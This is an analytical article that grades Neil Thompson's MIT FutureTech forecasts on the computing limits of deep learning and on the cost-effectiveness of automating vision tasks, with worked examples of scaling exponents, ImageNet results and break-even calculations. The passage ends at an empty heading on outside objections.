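# Neil Thompson's forecasts on the cost of AI automation and the limits of computing power

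## What Thompson's group forecast and how the forecasts can be graded

Neil Thompson is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies the economics of computing and artificial intelligence (AI). He directs MIT FutureTech, a research group that dates from 2019 and has more than 110 members, according to the profile page *Neil Thompson*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. About half are economists, and the rest are computer scientists and engineers. Thompson explained this mix at a public event in Washington, transcribed in Brookings' *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026). He said that economists who study only today's AI cannot say much about where it is heading, while people impressed by the technology tend to assume that it will soon be everywhere, even though firms still have to decide to adopt it.

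Two of the group's papers contain forecasts that are now old enough to check. Thompson, Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso posted *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in 2020 and revised it in 2022. They reviewed more than 1,000 research papers on image recognition, translation and other areas, according to *The computational limits of deep learning*, a short summary from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. They concluded that progress in AI depended on ever more computing power, and that this could not go on for long.

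The other paper, *Beyond AI Exposure*, is about the cost of putting AI to work. In January 2024 it estimated that only 23% of the wages US firms paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating. Maja Svanberg, Wensu Li and Thompson wrote it at MIT with Martin Fleming of the Productivity Institute and Brian Goehring of IBM, and a joint MIT-IBM laboratory paid for the project.

Neither paper seems to have been published in a journal. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Neil Thompson* lists the deep learning paper as appearing at the Computing within Limits workshop in 2023. The automation paper came out as a working paper, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy named no journal when it listed the paper again in May 2026.

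### Compute, benchmarks and power laws

Both papers concern deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". The arithmetic uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for each example, usually going through the whole collection many times.

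Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a network. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Svanberg and colleagues use the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per connection for each example, two to produce the output and about four to work out the corrections. A network with 100 million connections therefore needs 600 million FLOP per example. Training it on a million photographs, with 50 passes through them, takes 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or about two hours on a chip that does four trillion operations a second. The price of a FLOP can fall while the number needed stays the same. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute, can reduce that number.

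Researchers compare networks by scoring them on a benchmark, a fixed test set. ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for vision, is a collection of photographs in which the network has to name the object. The error rate is the share of photographs it gets wrong.

The argument about computing limits turns on how much extra compute a lower error rate requires. Thompson and the other authors of the 2020 paper described the relation as a power law, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of another:

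compute ∝ (1 / error rate)<sup>k</sup>

The power *k* is the scaling exponent. If *k* is 2, halving the error rate takes 4 times the compute, and halving it twice takes 16 times. If *k* is 9, one halving takes 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, times the compute, and two halvings take about 262,000 times. Researchers have to estimate the exponent from the scattered results of past models, and a modest mistake in it throws off the compute estimate more with each halving. If the exponent were 8 instead of 9, two halvings would take about 66,000 times the compute, a quarter as much.

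### Exposure and cost-effectiveness

Economists studying which jobs AI could affect usually begin with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that splits occupations into tasks. Svanberg and colleagues used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, which are linked to 2,087 more general "direct work activities". The tasks alone were too broad. One task, for instance, covers both operating an ultrasound machine and interpreting the images, but only the interpreting is a job for computer vision. They therefore counted each pairing of a task with an activity as a separate task. They picked out 190 activities that looked suitable for computer vision and reviewed the resulting 1,922 pairs by hand, which left 420 vision tasks. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a *Fortune* article written with Damian Saccocio, gives a count of about 1,000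 vision tasks in roughly 800 occupations. He repeats the 23% but doesn't explain the different count.

A task on such a list is exposed, which means AI could do it, regardless of cost. An employer would not necessarily gain by letting AI do it.

At some car rental offices, an employee checks each returned car for scratches. A computer vision system could do this from photographs, so the task is exposed. In an invented example, one office takes back 20 cars a day, 300 days a year, and each check lasts three minutes. That is 300 hours of work a year, which at $25 an hour costs $7,500, or $37,500 over five years. A system as reliable as the employee costs $600,000 to build and $80,000 a year to maintain, or $1 million over the same five years. The office would lose money by buying it. A chain with 27 such offices would roughly break even, leaving aside the cameras and the running costs, and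 a chain with 500 would save a great deal. The task is equally exposed in all three cases, because the work and the technology are the same.

Svanberg and colleagues count a task as cost-effective to automate in a given firm if it is exposed and the AI system costs less over its lifetime than the labour it replaces. They consider only systems as accurate as the worker. They get the 23% by dividing the pay for all the cost-effective cases by the pay for all vision tasks. It is therefore a share of pay, not of jobs, and vision tasks account for only 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses.

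The older exposure studies gave much larger numbers, such as a 2023 estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. These studies were hard to check because they mostly gave no dates. Svanberg and colleagues knew of only one exception, a McKinsey report that put AI adoption between 4% and 55%, a range so wide that the forecast would be very hard to prove wrong. Exposure researchers are careful not to tie their scores directly to employment, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* points out.

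There is now some evidence that costs affect who adopts AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an index that combines exposure with workers' productivity, their pay and the cost of using AI. It accounts for almost 60% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure alone. However, they inferred the costs from adoption itself, which may partly explain the better fit. The result supports the distinction between exposure and cost-effectiveness but doesn't show whether the 23% figure was right.

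### Estimates, projections and judgements

The two papers contain at least three kinds of statement, though people often quote all of them as predictions. Evidence that would refute one kind can be irrelevant to another.

**Estimates of a present fact.** The 23% figure is one of these. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it from 2022 wages and April 2023 cloud computing prices, and Thompson specified in November 2026 that it applied "at the costs of the time". A very cheap vision system sold in 2026 therefore does not count against it. Evidence from the period itself could, such as records showing that vision projects in 2022 and 2023 cost far less than the paper assumed, or that employers would have accepted lower accuracy. For around 40% of the tasks, the required accuracy was higher than any in the data behind the cost formula, so Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate, which makes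 this an obvious place to look for mistakes. An independent estimate near 23% for the same years would support the figure.

Adoption figures are weaker evidence than they look. The estimate concerns where automation would be profitable, but firms can be slow to adopt profitable technology, and they also buy technology that is unprofitable. A low adoption rate in a single year therefore shows little. If nearly all firms with a strong case for automation declined it for years, there would be reason to suspect that the paper had left out some cost.

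A newer estimate can also differ from an older one because the method has changed. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), the group's successor paper, puts the firm-level share at about 11%. The 2024 model let a firm either automate a task or leave it alone, whereas the 2026 model lets the firm choose how much of the task to automate. Most of the savings in the 11% come from partial automation, where AI does some of the task and a person does the rest. The change in the estimate therefore doesn't show that automation became less attractive between the two papers.

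Svanberg and colleagues also calculated how many of the vision tasks would become worth automating as AI systems got cheaper. If the cost of a system fell by 50% a year, half of the tasks would be worth automating by 2026. If it fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Both calculations assume a rate of cost decline rather than forecast one.

A projection of the form "if A, then B" fails if A happens and B does not, and gains support if both happen. If A does not happen, the projection is untested, whether or not B happens. Suppose costs fell by only 20% a year, but half of vision work still became worth automating by 2026. Either the wider model would be wrong or something outside it would have changed, but the projection that assumes a 50% annual fall would not be refuted. If costs fell slowly and little vision work became worth automating, that projection would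 not be confirmed either.

So the grader first has to check whether condition A came true, and A is hard to meet. Halving every year from 2022 to 2026 brings the cost down to one sixteenth. A fall of 20% a year leaves 41% of the original cost, and a fall of 10% leaves 66%. The cost also covers the whole system, including the engineers and the data. If engineering makes up 60% of a system's cost, data 30% and computing 10%, halving the price of computing alone every year for four years cuts the total by about 9%. A steep drop in the price of computing, or of using a language model, therefore does not show that A came true.

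The calculation also keeps everything else in the model constant and assumes that each firm builds its own system. If one provider sold the same system to thousands of firms, much more vision work could become worth automating even if the cost of building the system didn't fall. The paper treats that possibility separately. B is about work that is worth automating, which again is not the same as work that has been automated.

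If system costs don't fall at the rate the forecast assumes, the model can still be tested, because it produces a different curve for each rate of decline. Someone who knew how fast costs had actually fallen could run the model at that rate and compare the result with a new estimate of what is worth automating. This would be a fair test of the model, but not of the sentence people quote, which assumes a different rate.

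**Judgements about the future.** The claim in the 2020 paper that progress along current lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable is an unconditional judgement, so evidence can test it in a way that may not be possible for the 50% projection. But the claim has no date or threshold. An unsustainable trend can continue for years, so someone defending the claim can always say that the end is late.

One way to grade such a claim is to compare it with what someone who disagreed in 2020 would have expected, which is presumably that developers would keep buying much more computing power, that performance would keep rising because of it, and that the results would be worth the money. The longer this continues, the weaker the claim becomes. MIT CSAIL sums up the paper's view as a choice between finding ways to improve without more computing power and seeing performance stagnate, and either outcome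 would support the claim. Progress that comes from more computing power and better methods together is harder to grade, because the grader has to work out how much each contributed. It helps that the same four authors put a year and an error rate on their extrapolation in a 2021 magazine article.

Thompson's later wordings can be harder to grade than the original. At the June 2026 event, according to the Brookings transcript, Thompson attributed about 80% of the improvement in larger models to more computing power, and compared AI to a car industry that goes from the Model T to a Ferrari, with better cars each year at a much higher price. Thompson concluded that "we can't always just keep scaling up the cost". Hardly anyone would dispute that, and no particular year of progress could contradict it. A January 2024 interview, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research May Calm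 Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024), is hard to grade for a similar reason. Thompson was confident that the automation model would remain a useful guide in the coming years unless AI progress took "a dramatically different turn", but the interview doesn't define what would count as dramatic.

In the automation paper, Svanberg and colleagues judge that job losses from AI will be "substantial, but also gradual". They provide a benchmark for this forecast: about 11% of US private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019 in the ordinary course of business. They expect a noticeable shock at first, as firms automate tasks that have just become worth automating, followed by yearly losses of vision work well below 11%. *The last mile problem in AI*, the group's later summary of the model published by Brookings, also describes two phases, with significant disruption in the first.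 An early burst of automation would therefore fit the forecast, but losses of vision work that stayed above 11% year after year would contradict it.

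## The argument that computing power would limit deep learning, and what happened

Thompson and his three co-authors argued from statistical theory and the record of past models, then extrapolated from that record to estimate a price. The theory and the measurements could be right even if the extrapolation was wrong, so each needs a separate check.

### Why compute should grow at least with the fourth power

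At best, the typical error of a statistical estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting the error to 1/*k* takes *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many examples. Thompson and his coauthors add that deep learning works best with more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow by *k*<sup>2</sup> as well. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows by *k*<sup>4</sup>. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times the examples, 4 times the parameters and 16 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times the compute.

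Thompson and his co-authors used a simulation to show how this flexibility increases the data and computing a model needs. In the simulation, 10 factors out of a possible 1,000 determined the answer. A model that started with the right 10 factors needed 15 observations to do well. A model that had to consider all 1,000 needed 1,500 observations to match it, or 175 with a standard technique that pushes the weights of useless factors towards zero. The technique reduced the data needed far more than it reduced the computing. Deep learning resembles the model that used this technique, in that it needs more computing because nobody tells it in advance which factors matter.

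Thompson and his co-authors call the fourth power a back-of-the-envelope result. The square-root rule concerns the average error of a numerical estimate, and they apply it by analogy to the share of photographs a model misidentifies. The claim about parameters also no longer holds for language models, which developers now train on far more words than the models have parameters. But compute still grows roughly with the square of the data, because developers still enlarge the model and the data together.

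### What past models showed

The dataset had 1,058 papers in 2020 and 1,527 in the 2022 revision from MIT CSAIL, but few of them reported how much computing power was used. The revision's main ImageNet estimate is based on 80 models.

In 2020, Thompson and his coauthors estimated the ImageNet exponent at 9 (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), counting the arithmetic for a single pass through the network. In their 2022 revision, they counted the arithmetic for all of training and got about 12 (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 14.1). They also estimated compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time, which gave an exponent of about 14 in 2020 and 10.8 in 2022.

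The revision's main example uses the exponent of 10.8. The best model of the time had an error rate of 9%. Getting to 5% means improving by a factor of 9/5, or 1.8, which would take about 570 times the compute (1.8<sup>10.8</sup>). The ends of the exponent's confidence interval, 9.5 and 12.3, give about 270 and 1,400 times the compute. Other benchmarks had far less data. For picking out names of people and places in text, there were only 12 models, and the exponent's confidence interval ran from 20 to 200.

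In July 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objected that Thompson and his coauthors had gathered scattered results and ignored the researchers who study scaling by experiment. These researchers train the same design at many sizes and change as little else as possible. Models from different papers also differ in their data, tuning and age, so a line fitted to their results combines the effects of those differences with the effect of size.

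The MIT CSAIL authors responded to these experiments in a section added in 2022. They argued that some of the experiments measure how models scale down, which can be a poor guide to how they scale up. If a researcher shrinks a leading model and its performance collapses, the resulting curve is steep and makes compute look very effective. In the extreme case, a model that became useless with one FLOP less would seem to scale very well, but extra compute might not improve it. Their example is NASNet, a family of image networks whose results imply an exponent of 5.3. At the compute of one of the largest vision models, that curve gives an error rate of 6.85%, more than two points below the record, but no NASNet had come close to that rate.

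This is a good reason to distrust NASNet's curve, but it doesn't answer Gwern's complaint about mixed causes. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the simple regression attributes the effect of both to compute. In the revision, adding the year to the regression raised the exponent from 12.1 to 15.5. If methods stopped improving, halving the error would then take about 46,000 times the compute, compared with 4,400 on the simple estimate.

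In the same regression, three years of better methods reduce error as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If compute doesn't grow, the predicted error falls from 9% to 5% in about 12 years. If compute grows fivefold a year, the same drop takes slightly less than four years. So even the paper's own equation describes progress that continues but becomes more expensive.

There is also the question of whether the curve goes on falling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, quote a curve that other researchers fitted to vision transformers, a newer type of image network:

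error rate = 0.09 + 0.26 / (*C* + 0.01)<sup>0.35</sup>

Here *C* is compute. The part of the error above 9% halves with roughly every sevenfold increase in compute, less than the sixteenfold increase that the theory gives as a minimum. The error never falls below 9%, whereas under a pure power law enough compute could achieve any error rate.

### The forecast of 5% error by 2025

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) gave their forecast a date in a magazine article, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. They wrote that recent gains might suggest an error rate of 5% on ImageNet by 2025, and that training such a system would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. A year later, the revision cut the estimated compute and cost to a hundredth of these figures. Both academic versions also fitted an exponential curve, which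 matched past results about as well but gave very different forecasts.

| Version | Curve | Compute for 5% error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Power law | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | $10<sup>11</sup> |
| 2020 | Exponential | 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | $10<sup>19</sup> |
| 2022 | Power law | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $10<sup>9</sup> |
| 2022 | Exponential | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | $10<sup>14</sup> |

The power-law forecast fell partly because the record error rate had improved from 11.5% to 9%, and partly because the hardware-based exponent had dropped from about 14 to 10.8. The $100 billion figure can't have come from the ninth power mentioned in the magazine article, because starting at 11.5%, a ninth power gives about 1,800 times the compute, while the forecast assumes about 100,000 times.

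Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums, and wrote that it would be unreasonable to assume researchers would follow the curve all the way. They expected researchers either to find more efficient methods or to give up on the problem, in which case progress would "languish". They gave the numbers to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become.

ImageNet scores have hardly moved since then. The record in the 2022 revision was an error rate of 9.0%, from a model called CoCa. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) removed the photographs that show none of the 1,000 classes and compared ten models on the rest. The best, EVA-02, had an error rate of 8.7% on the original labels. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 10.7% as the best result for a procedure that trains only a simple final layer on top of a finished network.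 Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, report large gains, but they test models on batches in which 92% of the photographs, on average, belong to the same class. No model seems to have reached an error rate of 5% on the ordinary test by 2025.

A shortage of compute is probably not the main reason. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 test photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show no listed class. A model that named only things in the picture would therefore have an error rate of at least 12% on the official test. To reach 5%, a model has to reproduce more than half of the wrong labels. The problem was already visible when Thompson's group was writing its first version. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that the original labels matched their corrected ones only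 90.0% of the time, slightly less often than the best models' predictions did.

EVA-02 has an error rate of 3.1% on photographs that show only one of the listed classes and whose old and new labels agree. EfficientNet-L2, a design researchers were already using in 2020, has an error rate of 4.0% on them. These photographs are easier than the full set, so the results don't count as reaching the forecast's 5% error rate. But they suggest that problems with the labels accounted for much of the remaining gap, in which case there seems to have been little reason to spend $1 billion closing it.

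### Compute, spending and better methods

Outside ImageNet, developers improved their methods and also spent far more. According to growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues compiled from earlier studies, the compute used to train deep learning models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. FLOP per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year as hardware improved, so spending on training must have grown about 3.6-fold a year. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes about four years to grow 570-fold, the increase in the ImageNet example.

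Methods have improved faster than the 2020 paper estimated, at least for language models. Its estimate of a tenfold gain in performance per FLOP every three years equals 2.15 times a year. A 2024 study of language models, which Thompson co-wrote, found a gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 22 times in three years. Over six years, the slower rate gives a factor of 100 and the faster one about 480.

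Compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved 2.8-fold a year, so effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods, grew 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 48% of the increase comes from higher spending, 13% from cheaper hardware and 39% from better methods. This split is rough because the two rates cover different models and periods. But higher spending contributed the most, which doesn't fit the choice between efficiency and stagnation that the MIT CSAIL authors posed.

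The 2020 version also raised the possibility that better methods mostly help models behind the leading edge. But a 2025 study by members of the group found that much of the progress in methods depends on scale, with larger gains for models trained on more compute (cited in Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026).

Most of the extra compute went into generative language models, the kind behind today's chatbots and coding agents. The revised forecast excludes them because it covers only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI agents moved from answering questions to completing tasks in 2025, although they still failed about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. Models scored between 60% and 90% on evaluations in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The models available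 at the end of 2026 are stronger than those.

All of this is consistent with diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 6.5. That is less than ImageNet requires, though it is still a large increase. But a developer whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year would achieve a 90-fold increase in about 20 months.

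Whether the cost stops progress also depends on what the results are worth, which the 2020 paper does not estimate. The magazine article describes a European supermarket chain that dropped a system for predicting purchases. It worked markedly better than the old system, but executives judged that it would cost too much to train and run. For the largest AI developers, by contrast, Fogelson and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, report that revenue has so far grown fast enough to justify exponential growth in the compute behind leading models.

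The word "soon" in the 2020 argument has therefore held up badly, at least for language models. The claim that spending cannot keep growing at this rate is much more likely to be right. At 3.6-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $600 billion in five years.

### From a limit on progress to "meek models"

In 2025 the group drew a different conclusion from diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues argued that they would let cheap models catch up with expensive ones. They call a model "meek" if its developer has a small, fixed budget, such as $1,000. The argument uses a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word:

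loss = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7. Each year, better hardware and methods multiply both developers' effective compute by about 3.9 (1.4 × 2.8). The leading developer also multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year. Its loss falls faster at first, but improvements shrink as it nears 1.7, and the gap between its loss and the meek model's narrows.

With these values, if both start with $1,000, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and about 0.01 after 20. The long-run result is purely theoretical, because by year 20 the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single model. The timing also depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

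The paper's evidence is mixed. Among models in a fixed, low price range, the best scores have moved closer to the best scores overall. In a comparison by model size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. The paper also limits its argument to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data it generates itself, may not be approaching the same floor.

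A year later Fogelson and colleagues, again including Thompson, showed that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a benchmark, and keeps rising towards its limit as compute grows, the cheap model must eventually catch up. If the score has no maximum, the leader usually keeps an advantage, unless the score rises extremely slowly with compute.

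Two models can perform almost equally well on one measure and very differently on another. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a better one in 0.1%. On a test with single-step questions, they score 99% and 99.9%. On a long task where every step has to be right, the first model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps and the second about 693. A firm that wants to hand over whole projects might pay a lot for the better model, but one that only needs short, routine answers would have little reason to.

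Chess programs can also be measured in both ways, by how they do against people and how they do against other programs. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so more compute doesn't raise a program's win rate against people, although it may still help against other programs. Even a tiny lead can be worth paying for in a winner-take-all contest.

The 2026 paper refines the group's own argument, so it is not an outside test of it. It also leaves open whether the leaders will keep increasing their spending. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" because if it stops growing fast enough to pay for more compute, the difference in compute between leading and meek models may shrink.

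## When a vision task is cheaper to automate than to leave to people

An employer adopting AI spends most of the money on adapting a model to one job and keeping it working, and rarely pays to train a leading model. Svanberg and colleagues estimated the cost of adapting and maintaining a model for each vision task and compared it with the pay the system would save.

### From a task to a price

The team left driving and flying out of its 420 vision tasks because a vision system would be only one part of the machinery that replaces a driver or pilot. It also left out tasks whose standard changes every time, such as checking how costumes look on stage, and tasks with a simpler solution than computer vision, such as reading a gauge that could report its value electronically. A wider list would have raised the share of pay that goes to vision tasks above 1.6%.

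For each task, the team asked people who knew the occupation what the highest acceptable error rate was for a qualified worker. They recruited these people on Prolific, a website for paid surveys, and got about nine answers per task. They found nobody for 33 tasks, so they used the average required accuracy of the other tasks, 92%. Respondents also said whether pictures of the work and records of its outcome already existed and, if not, how expensive they would be to collect, from "very cheap" to "very expensive". The team assigned dollar amounts to these ratings, from half a cent to $15.63 per picture or record.

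The formula for how many labelled images a required accuracy takes comes from *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024). It is a steep power law, so halving the error takes about 320 times as many images. For a system that only has to distinguish two equally common classes, such as fresh and spoiled food, the formula gives about 800 images for 92% accuracy, 40,000 for 95% and 13 million for 97.5%. At 32 cents per labelled image, the model's price for "cheap" data, those images would cost about $255, $13,000 and $4.1 million.

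Engineering costs $1,765,000 for a six-month project and $242,840 a year for maintenance, whatever the task. Computing costs very little. The model assumes a network the size of VGG-19, a 2014 design with 144 million parameters. Training it on 13 million images would cost about $16 at the paper's cloud prices, and running the system costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. Nearly all the money goes to people and data, so cheaper chips would hardly change the results.

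The team adds up these costs over five years, with new data and retraining every year. They use a discount rate of 5%, so a payment due in a year counts for about 5% less than the same payment today. They compare the total with the cost of the workers:

yearly labour cost = number of workers × wage × share of their duties ÷ 0.69

Wages make up 69% of what US employers spend on compensation, so dividing wages by 0.69 adds the cost of benefits. The firm automates the task if the system costs less than five years of this labour, discounted at the same rate.

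Labour costs grow in proportion to the number of workers, while most of the AI system's cost stays the same. The two costs are equal at what Svanberg and colleagues call the minimum viable scale, an idea they take from an MIT master's thesis by Borge (2022). The AI system is cheaper than people only above that scale.

### The bakery

The paper's example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a vision system that spotted spoiled food could save about $14,000 a year in wages, or $21,000 with benefits. Maintenance alone would cost $242,840 a year, so the bakery would lose money even if it got the system for free.

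Svanberg and colleagues give enough figures to calculate how large a bakery must be for automation to break even, though they don't do the calculation themselves. At a 5% discount rate, five yearly payments starting now are worth 4.55 payments today. Engineering therefore costs $1,765,000 plus 4.55 × $242,840, or about $2.87 million. Each baker's checking costs $4,174 a year with benefits, or about $19,000 over the five years after discounting. Automation therefore breaks even at about 151 bakers.

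The paper also has a "bare-bones" version, for cases where an existing model needs little adapting and the data and computing are free. Two part-time engineers do the work.

| | Full project | Bare-bones |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Engineering over five years, discounted | $2.87 million | $723,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 151 | about 38 |

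The break-even figure of 151 bakers leaves out the cost of data. If 92% accuracy is enough and pictures are cheap, including that cost hardly changes the figure. But if the system has to be right 97.5% of the time, the bakery must spend $4.1 million on images at the start and the same amount on images for each year's retraining, which raises the break-even point to about 1,360 bakers.

Both versions also assume that the bakery can turn saved time into money. If five bakers each save 6% of their time, the total is 30% of one job, which is too little to eliminate a position. With 151 bakers, the total is about nine jobs, so the bakery can more easily reduce its wage bill.

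### What the model found

Across US non-farm businesses, 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, and 8% include at least one that is worth automating. Because vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of any occupation, Svanberg and colleagues prefer to measure them by their share of pay. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay. Those worth automating account for 0.4% of all pay, or 23% of the pay for vision tasks (calculated before rounding).

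The ratio for jobs is almost the same, which may be why people confuse the two. In *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, an article from MIT's business school, Stackpole writes that high costs and technical obstacles might spare roughly three in four jobs for now. But by the paper's count, 92% of jobs have no vision task worth automating.

Most of the 23% is in very large firms. The median employee works for a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no vision work is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. A firm with more than a million employees could profitably automate all but 15%, according to the team's summary for Brookings.

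These results depend on how many people in a firm do the same task, which Svanberg and colleagues had to guess. They assumed that a firm with one site has ten occupations of equal size, and that the number of occupations grows slowly as the firm adds sites. A one-site firm in the model therefore has 151 bakers only if it employs about 1,510 people, whereas at a real industrial bakery a much larger share of the staff might be bakers. They reply that even if every firm had one occupation, the value of automating a task would rise only tenfold. But the assumption may matter more than they suggest, because tenfold is more than three doublings, and in their own tests a single doubling of the value raises the 23% to 30%.

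They tested many other changes to the model:

| Change | Share of vision pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| AI system worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Any single cost assumption made more favourable | 33% at most |
| Bare-bones costs | 49% |
| One system per task for the whole US economy | 88% |

Costs have to fall by a large factor to make many more vision tasks worth automating, because the value of automating a task varies widely. Some tasks, in small firms with low wages, would not be worth automating even if the system cost $1,000, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. Svanberg and colleagues conclude that exponential decreases in cost produce only linear increases in the share of tasks worth automating.

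The 88% accounts for the cost of developing and running the systems but not, according to a footnote in the Brookings summary, the cost of selling and administering them. One system per industry would be enough to achieve most of the gain. Svanberg and colleagues still doubted that AI-as-a-service would spread quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their data, and sellers of business software can close as few as 20% of their deals. In their simulations, significant automation happens within a decade if the scale of deployment grows by 20% a year, but takes decades if it grows by 5% a year.

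Thompson and his coauthors expected falling costs to account for more of the automation. In their simulation where costs halve every year, tasks that make up half of the pay for vision work are cheaper to automate by 2026, but some tasks are still cheaper to leave to people in 2042. They write that if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take "decades" for vision tasks to become worth automating. Even if costs halved every year and firms automated each task as soon as doing so saved money, the work lost would peak at 6% to 8% of vision pay a year.

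Svanberg and colleagues also tested the model on past data. An earlier study had compared how well different measures of exposure predicted the risk of receiving unemployment benefits between 2010 and 2020, by broad occupational group, state and month. Svanberg and colleagues added two measures, the share of vision tasks and how close those tasks are to being cheaper to automate. Together these explained 10.9% of the variance, compared with 10.7% for the best other measure and under 3% for most of the rest.

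This is weak support. The lead over the best rival is tiny, and system costs from 2023 are poor evidence of who lost a job in 2010. Vision tasks are also such a small part of pay that automating them could hardly have caused unemployment. The two measures probably identify occupations that were risky for other reasons.

### The weakest premises

The team carried out 35 case studies but took the engineering cost from a single project, which predicted a series of numbers over time and did not involve images. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, together account for 82% of the cost of building it. At the $16,666 a month that each of the client's own engineers cost, the same work would cost about $925,000, and the bakery would break even at about 107 bakers. To address such doubts, Svanberg and colleagues varied engineering costs from a fifth of the base figure to double. Even at a fifth,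 the tasks worth automating account for no more than 33% of the pay for vision work.

The accuracy estimates are harder to defend. The team had to extrapolate for the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than 95% accuracy. Small errors in the survey also lead to large errors in the estimated cost. If workers answer 96% where 95% would do, the formula gives more than six times as many images. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have only a vague idea of how many errors are acceptable, or may count errors from other parts of the job.

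Thompson and his co-authors defend their estimate by noting that they also tried two other scaling laws and varied the required accuracy. Roughly doubling the error allowed on every task keeps the share at or below 33%. The paper is inconsistent about the other scaling laws. Its results section reports no substantial changes, but its limitations section warns that the extrapolations "can have more substantial effects".

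Another problem with changing only the engineering cost or only the data cost is that the other can still make a task too expensive to automate. The bare-bones version cuts engineering costs to about a quarter of the base figure and makes data free. Its engineering costs are slightly higher than in the most favourable engineering test, but the share worth automating is 49% instead of at most 33%. Since computing is so cheap in this model, the difference must come mainly from the free data. If engineering and data were both much cheaper than the paper assumed, its 23% estimate would be far too low, although about half of vision pay would still not be worth automating.

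The model also treats automation as all or nothing. It counts a system as useless if it makes more mistakes than the worst acceptable worker, because an employer would dismiss a person who did so badly. This is reasonable if the aim is to replace the worker completely, but a firm could instead let the system handle the easy cases and leave the rest to people. The high cost of accuracy makes this attractive. In the example with fresh and spoiled food, settling for 92% accuracy instead of 97.5% saves about $4.1 million on the first set of images alone. Svanberg and colleagues left such uses to other work. Li and colleagues later dropped the all-or-nothing assumption and argued that sharing a task between AI and people is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, rather than a stage on the way to full automation.

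The model also leaves out systems that are better than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues argue that extra accuracy is so expensive that a system equal to the worker will nearly always become profitable first. They accept that an AI system could have other advantages, such as making it easier to add a night shift, but people have some too, such as doing other jobs when work is slow. The argument about accuracy is sound if each firm pays for the accuracy of its own system, but weaker if a firm can use a general model that another company paid to train and that is already more accurate than the firm's workers.

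### Objections from outside the group

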